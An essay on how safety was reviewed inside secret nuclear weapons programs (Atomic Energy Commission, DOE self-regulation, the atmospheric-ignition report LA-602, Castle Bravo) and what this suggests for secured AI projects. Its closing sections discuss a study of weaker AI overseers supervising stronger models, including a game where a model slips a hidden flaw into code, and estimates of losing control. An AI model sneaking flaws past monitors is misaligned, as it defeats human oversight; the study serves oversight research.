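# Safety oversight inside secret nuclear and defense programs, and what it suggests for secured AI projects

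## How secret weapons programs were reviewed for safety, and by whom

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built their first nuclear weapons in programs closed to almost everyone outside them. Even without a war, a plant could release radioactive material over nearby towns, a worker could start a chain reaction by bringing pieces of uranium or plutonium too close together, and a test explosion could be far larger than its designers had calculated. The inspectors, judges, reporters and rival experts who normally scrutinize a dangerous industry could not see the work, so the programs relied on their own safety staff, on outside scientists who had agreed to keep secrets, and later on bodies that legislators set up to review safety.

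People now compare AI projects with these programs. Wellerstein (2013), a historian, noted in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that almost every week someone called for a new version of the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, for causes from cancer to solar power. People have since proposed a government project of this kind for advanced AI. AI companies already run what can be called secured AI projects, in which they restrict access to the model, the results and the staff for security reasons.

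In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus such as uranium-235 or plutonium, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material, in a given shape and surroundings, that can sustain this reaction. Fusion joins light nuclei, mainly forms of hydrogen, and a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start it. Fission also produces radioactive fragments such as iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. People take in iodine-131 through food, especially milk, and it collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, where it can cause cancer. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a curie, an older unit, equals 37 billion becquerels.

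### The secrecy rules

Atomic secrecy began with scientists, before the government took much interest. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that German chemists showed in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and by February 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues to hold back their results. The first attempts failed, but by June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. American scientists' decision to withhold one paper is about as good an argument for secrecy as this history offers. The paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

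Besides withholding papers from outsiders, secret programs keep results from insiders through compartmentation, which divides a program into parts whose staff do not know about one another's work. Many scientists later blamed the military for it, but Quist traces it to the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists that advised the armed forces from 1940 and wanted to prove that academics could keep secrets. The committee's own secretary later thought such rigid separation had been unnecessary, though he believed it had made the services more willing to trust the scientists. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project (the bomb program from 1942), applied compartmentation everywhere. He allowed people only the information they needed to do their jobs, a rule known as need-to-know. A clearance, granted after a background check, makes someone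 eligible to see classified information, and need-to-know determines which information they may see.

These rules had purposes besides guarding against spies. Groves testified in 1954 that his leading scientists would have neglected their own parts of the project if he had told them about all of it. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, told the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that such secrecy was essential "to avoid interference" with a command of that kind, and that nobody could impose it in peacetime. Quist takes the remark as only a hint that Groves used secrecy partly to keep other people out of his way.

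The project also kept Congress out. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organized wartime science for President Roosevelt, advised him that defending the budget before a committee would ruin the secret, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Wellerstein describes how officials turned away members of Congress who tried to audit the project, while its cost rose from Bush's guess of $400 million to about $2 billion. Eventually a few chosen legislators learned enough to approve the money and keep the others quiet. The project's security staff still handled over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Soviet intelligence also penetrated the project deeply, and Wellerstein remarks that the secrecy worked on Congress and the American public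 but not on Stalin.

After the war Congress turned these habits into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept with small changes. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody discovers it, which is why it is called "born classified" or "born secret", and the government decides only whether to release it.

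The rule also applies to people who have never worked for the government. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had taken over the bomb program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused to drop a hydrogen-bomb article in 1979, the government won a preliminary injunction against it, then abandoned the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist counts that as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. Since 1998, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy, acting personally and in writing, has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. An Energy Secretary first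 did so in 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes.

The definition of Restricted Data includes the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, so it probably covered much of what a doctor or farmer living near a weapons plant would have wanted to know about safety. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act let officials publish data that posed no "undue risk" to the common defense, whereas before they had to find that publication would not adversely affect it at all. The Act also led to two grades of clearance, "Q" for full access and "L" for less sensitive material. But an outside engineer who wanted to check a weapons plant still needed a clearance and a recognized need to know, and the agency that ran the plant controlled both.

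### From the Manhattan Project to the Department of Energy

The 1946 Act moved the nuclear program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, to oversee the commissioners. The AEC held a near monopoly on nuclear technology for eight years, until the 1954 Act opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history by the historian of the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, identifies three jobs the AEC then had to do at once: make weapons, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from nuclear power's hazards.

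This conflict of interest can do harm even when officials act in good faith. An agency that produces something has to answer for its schedule every month. Somebody gets blamed when a reactor is late, but nobody gets credit for preventing an accident, because the accident never happens. Under that pressure, officials settle doubtful safety questions in favor of going ahead. Walker puts it more kindly, saying that the AEC's officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors.

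The clearest early example concerned a civilian reactor. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces new fuel as it runs, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reported internally that too little was known to assure that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip at a budget hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although his agency had not yet ruled on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's conclusions. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee the report only if it would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also declined to give the governor of Michigan a copy.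 On August 2 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with the word "conditional" added. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that they would not ordinarily grant a permit knowing so little, but said that waiting might delay an important program.

In fairness to the AEC, the company had promised to run tests on the open questions and still needed a separate license to operate the reactor. The episode still led to reform in 1957, when Congress wrote the advisory panel into law, made its reports on license applications public and required public hearings on every reactor application. These changes applied to commercial licensing and did not open the weapons plants to public scrutiny.

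The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC at that point but advised against it, mainly because a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. This was a serious objection. In a young and secret technology, most of the people who understand the hazards work for the producer, so a separate regulator might be more independent but less competent. By the early 1970s the balance had shifted toward a split. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of emergency cooling, the system that should flood a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. About 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The test core was nine inches long, against 144 in a power reactor, so the result proved little about real plants. It was still disturbing, and the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the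 Joint Committee while a task force worked on an answer. The news got out, and the hearings that followed ran for 135 days. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse.

By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. They had different reasons; President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on January 19, 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) on October 1, 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

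The 1974 reform, which people often cite as the cure for the AEC's conflict of interest, left that conflict in place where secrecy was greatest. The NRC took over the civilian reactors, but the weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then to DOE, which continued to regulate itself. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, states that DOE and its predecessors had held legal authority to regulate their own nuclear and worker safety since 1946, with no outside body to license or inspect them. In 1996 DOE endorsed a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years, as GAO told Congress in testimony also titled *Department of Energy* (1998). DOE's position had become uncertain by the time of that testimony, and by 2002 officials called it "neutral". GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found DOE still regulating more than 200 "high-hazard"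 nuclear facilities that its contractors operated.

The division between DOE and NRC oversight has recently shifted for civilian reactors as well. Under a pilot program, DOE now authorizes some experimental commercial reactors itself, including several outside its laboratories. Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) details a complaint by three Democratic House members that DOE staff had "broken the firewall" between the department and the NRC. In April 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies use earlier DOE or military approvals to help show that a reactor meets some NRC safety requirements, according to the law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026).

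### Four kinds of reviewer

Four kinds of reviewers checked the safety of secret work. In-house reviewers work for the program they check. They can know more than anyone else, and they can act within hours if their chief lets them. Their weakness is that the same chief is usually responsible for production too. When GAO examined it in 2008, DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security was an in-house reviewer that helped write and enforce the department's nuclear safety policy.

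Cleared advisers are outside experts with security clearances who can advise a program but cannot give it orders. Their careers do not depend on the program's schedule, and their reputations lend weight to their advice. But the program chooses them, decides what they need to know and may ignore their advice. The panel that doubted the Lake Erie reactor saw the application and reached a clear conclusion, but it was overruled.

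A statutory overseer is a body created by law, separate from the program, with a legal right to see the program's facilities and records. For the weapons plants, the main example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary, not to regulate. The Joint Committee held a related right earlier, since the 1954 Act required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Such a right is less useful when the overseer does not know there is anything to ask for. The AEC did not volunteer its panel's doubts in 1956, and it withheld the cooling tests in 1971.

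The last group of reviewers is the public. Its members have no clearance and see only what somebody releases or leaks, but they can use the courts and the press in ways that advisers cannot. In July 1971, in a suit that environmentalists had brought over the Calvert Cliffs power plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the new environmental law, and the agency gave way. More recently, Michigan Public (2026) reported that DOE officials had rewritten the department's safety rules for the pilot reactors and shared them with ten companies, and that the public did not know the new rules existed until NPR obtained copies.

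### Four questions, and a warning about the evidence

Four questions help distinguish a safety review that could prevent harm from one that only looked thorough on an organization chart. Who were the reviewers, and who did they work for? Which sites, people, documents and data could they access? Could they stop the work, or only advise against it? How much time passed between a safety event and its public disclosure (the disclosure lag)?

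A reviewer's access, its power to stop a project, and the time before the public learns of its findings are partly independent. The Lake Erie panel had good access but no power to stop the project, while the court in the Calvert Cliffs case had a great deal of power but no special access. The public heard of the panel's doubts within months, before the vote, only because a commissioner talked about them. Delay matters because outsiders cannot correct a mistake they have not heard of, and after a long delay the people responsible, and sometimes the people harmed, may be gone.

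Only declassified cases can be studied, and they are not a representative sample. DOE did not finish releasing the thirty-six-volume official history of the Manhattan Project until 2014, nearly seventy years after the war, and the CIA had removed some passages. Accidents that harmed many people or led to lawsuits were more likely to become public than near misses in a laboratory. Successful reviews may be missing too, since an objection that quietly stopped a dangerous experiment leaves a memo in a classified file that nobody has much reason to request. The surviving cases are therefore biased in both directions. They can show how particular reviews worked or failed, but not how often secret programs got safety wrong.

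## The calculations of atmospheric ignition and of the Castle Bravo yield

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, brought a small group of theorists to Berkeley, California, to judge whether an atomic bomb could work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the traditional story that they settled the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. One of the theorists, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

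The people who wanted the atomic bomb also had to decide whether it could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, because no outsider knew enough to raise the question. They correctly concluded that it could not, but the evidence for how they reached that conclusion before the first test is thinner than the popular story suggests. In 1954, American weapons scientists got a related calculation, the yield of the Castle Bravo test, badly wrong.

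### Teller's question and Compton's odds

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for making plutonium. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to overcome their electrical repulsion and found it "incredibly unlikely". John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells a shorter version in which Bethe came back an hour later and said "rubbish". Bethe recalled that Teller was persuaded very quickly, and Oppenheimer when he returned from seeing Compton.

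Compton kept worrying about atmospheric ignition. He had driven Oppenheimer to a lake to talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) cites Compton's memoir as saying that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Nobody had done those experiments by the time of the first test. Bethe said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation, nor the "much better" one that Emil Konopinski later made at Los Alamos, and that the idea was therefore "still spooking in his mind" after the war.

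In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage that made it famous. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, which seems to be a slip that other writers have repeated.

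Neither figure is very reliable. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) treats some details of the story as apocryphal. In Buck's text, three in a million is the risk Compton would accept, so it would be a strange coincidence if the calculated risk fell just below it. More importantly, nobody has produced a calculation that ends in a probability. The surviving analysis compares two rates of energy flow and gives a ratio.

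The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Shortly before it, Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first reactor, jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain it would not and that he worried only about the device meant to start the chain reaction. James Conant, a chemist and one of the chief administrators of wartime science, understood the physics less well. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the reaction people had joked about a few minutes earlier "had actually occurred".

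### What the physicists had written down before the test

The fullest surviving analysis is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Wellerstein dates the report to August 14, 1946, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, while an announcement by the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences gives April 1946. Both dates fall after the bomb had exploded three times, in New Mexico and over Japan. The released copy carries a record-room stamp from 1946. Popular accounts often place the report before Trinity, and Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) puts it about six months before the test.

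Less is known about the earlier work. Wellerstein has found a reference to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, numbered LA-001, but he has not seen the report. Bethe recalled "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague, but gave no dates. Bethe's own 1942 estimate apparently survives only in people's recollections. So the claim that the physicists had settled the matter before Trinity rests largely on what they said afterward.

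In October 1945, after the first atomic test but before LA-602, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein reads this remark partly as rhetoric, since playing up the old doubt made the new certainty look firmer. Even so, it fits poorly with Bethe's memory that everything had been "absolutely clear" before the test.

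### How LA-602 weighs gains against losses

Konopinski had attended the Berkeley meeting and had earlier held a research fellowship under Bethe. He and his co-authors decided to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain. They then compared the rate at which very hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation.

To estimate the gain, they needed nitrogen's fusion cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it. They assumed 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), roughly the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision that brought two nuclei into contact made them fuse. In a second version, they allowed for electrical repulsion, which makes fusion rare at lower energies. In both versions they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the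 energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They also checked reactions with hydrogen, in case the blast raised clouds of steam over the oceans, and reactions set off by the fragments of earlier ones, and found that neither could add much.

The energy loss comes from electrons. Fast nuclei share energy quickly with one another and slowly with the much lighter electrons. When electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"), which escape because air is so transparent to them. A large enough fireball might trap the X-rays, but according to the paper, filling it with radiation at the required temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could supply.

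"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines a "safety factor" as the rate at which heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion adds it. When the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. At lower temperatures the factor is in the thousands, because hardly any nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. It falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or some 116 billion degrees. The paper calls this decline the "only disquieting feature" of its result. Wiescher and Langanke note that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

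The report's calculation can be checked by hand. At 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei pass one another at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimeters per second on average, and a cubic centimeter of air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. Multiplying speed, density and the 2-barn cross section gives 0.15 collisions per nucleus per microsecond. Each fusion releases 17.7 MeV, or 8.85 MeV for each of the two nuclei, so the air gains about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond. The report's formula, 0.42 times the square root of the temperature in MeV, gives the same figure. The safety factor of 1.6 means that the electrons radiate energy away 1.6 times as fast, at about 2.1 MeV per nucleus per microsecond, so the air cools.

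The minimum safety factor of 1.6 is small, but it already includes the exaggerations. Later measurements suggest that the true cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, according to the forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, which works through the report in detail. If so, the gain at least halves and the minimum safety factor rises to about 3.2.

The bomb would also have to heat enough air. The paper estimates that an alpha particle from the fusion travels about 57 meters before it has passed on its energy, so much of the energy would escape from a smaller ball of hot air. A sphere with a 57-meter radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10³² MeV, and the electrons need somewhat more. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5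 × 10²⁶ MeV. Even if all of that energy heated the air, a bomb would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms. According to the paper, at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers a less comfortable case. If nitrogen fused only into oxygen and carbon, the reaction Bethe remembered Teller proposing, the products would stop sooner and a sphere of 7 meters might be large enough. That sphere has about 540 times less volume, so by the same arithmetic the bomb would have to fission about 2,800 kilograms if all its energy heated the air. That is roughly 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT), the size of the largest bomb ever exploded. The 1 percent limit would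 multiply this by a hundred. But the paper warns that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it loses less of its energy as radiation. The volume argument was therefore strong for the bombs of 1946 but weaker for the bombs Teller was already planning. For those, safety depended mainly on the balance between energy gained and energy lost, which is more favorable in this case because the oxygen-and-carbon reaction releases less energy.

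For very large bombs, the calculation also relied on Compton scattering, in which an electron and a particle of light collide and exchange energy. In a large volume of hot air, X-rays hit electrons on their way out and, on average, carry off some of the electrons' energy. The air therefore loses energy faster as the burning region grows. By the paper's estimate, the effect would matter once the reaction had spread on the order of a hundred meters. The forum post puts the extra margin at up to 340 percent, depending on the temperature.

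The abstract calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the last page is more cautious. It says that some "less simple mode of burning" might still maintain itself in the atmosphere, and calls this either a distant probability or a distant possibility. The scan is hard to read, and Wellerstein transcribes the word as "possibility". Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might cause a shock and radioactive contamination "catastrophic on a world-wide scale". The report concludes that the complexity of the argument and the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. It is odd to read this about bombs that the United States had already used twice in war. The laboratory that produced the report had also lost two physicists to accidental chain reactions within a year of Trinity.

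### Who checked the answer

Before the test, a very small group did every known check. Teller raised the worry, Bethe answered it, and Konopinski, who had worked under Bethe and attended the same Berkeley meeting, did the longer calculation at Teller's request. Teller then co-signed the report, which also defended the safety of the hydrogen bomb he was promoting. These people were probably the best qualified in the world, and Bethe had no obvious reason to deceive himself about the danger, but they shared their assumptions. Compton was best placed to act as an outside reviewer, but by Bethe's account he never saw the argument.

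The scientists seem not to have raised the risk of atmospheric ignition with American politicians. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he knew of no evidence that they had told civilian authorities. In Germany, Hitler did hear of the risk. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a glowing star. According to Inside Science, Germany's decision not to build a bomb had more to do with logistics than with this risk.

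A more independent challenge came in early 1946, before the Operation Crossroads tests in the Pacific, which were to include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who specialized in high pressure, wrote to Bethe that the water might ignite. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but objected to the reasoning, writing that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of so huge a catastrophe appeared "exceedingly weak". He also feared a public backlash against science if people later learned that the safety case had been flimsy. The letter reached General Groves, and Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted LA-602, but he could not tell whether it changed anything. Bethe published an article titled "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on March 15, 1946, within eight months of Trinity. The detailed calculation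 stayed classified until 1979.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the missing experiments in the early 1950s, using an accelerator it built to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him and his colleagues directly why anyone wanted the data. Need-to-know worked rather well here, since people who don't know what answer the program's leaders hope for can't easily bias their results toward it. But it also kept the scientists from suggesting other measurements that might have mattered more. They found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

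Those measurements mattered because physicists had already been wrong about fusion. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse. One of the team recalled that for a time Bethe "simply did not believe our results". In 1945–46 Los Alamos found that, at the energies that matter for weapons, deuterium and tritium fuse a hundred times more readily than two deuterium nuclei. Chadwick and colleagues explain that nobody had predicted this because it depends on a coincidence in the energy levels of the combined nucleus. A surprise of that size was less likely for nitrogen, because its nuclei collide much more like solid balls at billions of degrees, and the assumed cross-section of 2 barns already covered their full size. Still, the deuterium–tritium result shows why LA-602 called for experiments.

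The argument became public in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, published an essay called "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He cited Buck's figure of three in a million as though it were a scientific estimate, and asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Dudley conceded some of the criticism and proposed that ordinary hydrogen in the ocean might burn instead. The editor closed the exchange by noting that this reaction needs conditions like those inside the Sun. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also dismissed Dudley's fears, but in a classified letter that people without a clearance could not read.

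Dudley's physics was poor, but his request was sensible and probably led to the best answer. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a paper in *Physical Review A* that set out the conditions for a fusion reaction to travel through an atmosphere or an ocean. They concluded that it could not happen on Earth "under any circumstances". They calculated that a reaction could travel through the oceans only if the water held twenty times as much deuterium as it does and the bomb released 20 million megatons. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so this check still came from inside the weapons laboratories, but any physicist could now read the reasoning and look for a mistake.

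### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, was expected to yield about 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15.

The bomb's fuel combined deuterium with lithium, about 40 percent of it lithium-6 and 60 percent lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing during the explosion. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the lithium-7 also served as fuel. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium casing around the fuel. About two-thirds of the yield came from fission, which is why the bomb produced so much fallout. Harold Agnew,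 a Los Alamos physicist, told Richard Rhodes for *Dark Sun* (1995) that the laboratory had measured lithium with a technique that missed the lithium-7 reaction.

The error in yield was only one cause of the harm. The night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favorable, but the commanders went ahead. Radioactive coral ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and on an American weather station at Rongerik. The Navy evacuated Rongelap about two days later. In the following weeks many of its people developed skin burns and lost hair, and in later years many developed thyroid disease. On March 11 the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity in a "routine" test, that none had burns and that all were well.

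The official account might have held for some time if the ash had not also fallen on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Its 23 crewmen reached their home port of Yaizu on March 14 with radiation sickness, and *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story two days later. At the end of the month, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger area, though later accounts put it outside the zone the United States had announced. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. In February 1955 the AEC published its own account of the fallout, which described a contaminated area of about 7,000 square miles. The public learned of the accident within about two weeks only because the wind had carried the ash to people the program did not control. It took almost a year to learn the scale of the accident, and longer still to learn the part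 played by lithium-7.

### Ord's comparison

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. He observed that the scientists got one of these major thermonuclear calculations right and one wrong. He warned against inferring from this that the atmosphere had a 50 percent chance of igniting, but he thought the record was far too poor to stake humanity's future on.

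He had made the underlying argument more formally with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose that a scientific argument gives a tiny probability of catastrophe. The argument may itself be wrong, so the real probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If a sound argument implies a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a flawed one leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the risk implied by the argument itself. These numbers are only illustrative, but "three in a million" and "simply impossible" can both mislead in the same way, because they leave out the risk that the argument behind them is flawed.

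The two cases are weaker evidence about reliability than they look, though. Two cases cannot give an error rate, and both are famous because of their stakes or outcome, so they are not a representative sample. The calculations also had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, so they could err in either direction. Predictions for other tests in the same series did err in both directions. Romeo produced about 11 megatons against a predicted 4, while Koon produced about 110 kilotons against a predicted megaton. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit, so wherever an assumption was in doubt, they chose the one that made ignition more likely.

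Applying the method of the atmospheric ignition calculation to Bravo would have meant treating all the lithium as fuel until someone proved otherwise. The predicted yield of 6 megatons counted only 40 percent of the lithium as fuel, and scaling it up to all of the lithium gives 15 megatons, the actual yield. The exact match is partly luck, since the physics is more complicated, but the calculation would have shown the task force that it needed to plan for a much larger explosion. Bravo therefore discredits using a best estimate as a safety limit more than it discredits secret calculation in general.

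The Berkeley group's work on the hydrogen bomb is a fairer test of its reliability. At the same 1942 meeting, the group considered how to make such a bomb and reported that one method could be "guaranteed to work". Making one took a decade, and they had not foreseen many of the difficulties. Bethe told Horgan that they had thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and that it later proved very difficult. So the same people were confident and wrong about closely related physics. Their mistake happened to be in the reassuring direction, because fusion was harder to start than they believed. If it had been easier to start than they believed, Bethe's quick dismissal of Teller's question would look much less impressive.

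Ord is right about the kind of error to fear, however. The Bravo designers calculated correctly but left out a reaction, and LA-602 concedes the same kind of gap on its closing page, where it mentions a "less simple mode of burning". Exaggerating the known terms does not correct for a missing one. For ignition, there was some outside evidence to cover that gap. The wartime project's official history appealed to the general stability of matter in the universe, and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released energy equal to about 120 million megatons without igniting the oceans. Evidence from Earth's survival has a weakness, since nobody would be here to record an ignition, but other planets and stars can be observed too. No comparable natural record existed for a lithium bomb.

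### The "Compton constant"

People in AI now cite the ignition story as a precedent. In a 2026 comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a case of going ahead despite a possible catastrophe, and feared that competition with China would push AI developers to do the same. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* objects that the physicists had ruled the catastrophe out. The post describes their conclusion fairly, but the missing measurements and the lost 1943 report make the case less clear-cut than it implies.

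Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, drew a more constructive lesson in 2025, proposing that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superhuman AI, which he put at above 90 percent. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about the risk, and that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for international safety rules. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, studies whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

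The study models oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated d points below its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9 percent. In the study, language models played four games, including a debate and an attempt to slip a hidden flaw into computer code. The study then estimated how skill in each role grew with general ability.

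They then studied a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. The chain works only if every check succeeds. Suppose the task favors the overseer by 300 points. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 36 percent of the time, two steps of 200 points succeed 41 percent of the time, and four steps of 100 points succeed only 33 percent of the time. More steps make each check easier but add chances to fail. They estimated that, with the best number of steps, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed about 52 percent of the time for debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time for the other three games.

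These figures depend on strong assumptions. The overseen system has to be trying to win, losing the game has to correspond to losing control in the world, the trends measured on existing models have to continue for much stronger ones, and the chance of failure at each link has to be independent of the others. Tegmark's 90 percent goes beyond the experiments because it also depends on how developers would behave in a race.

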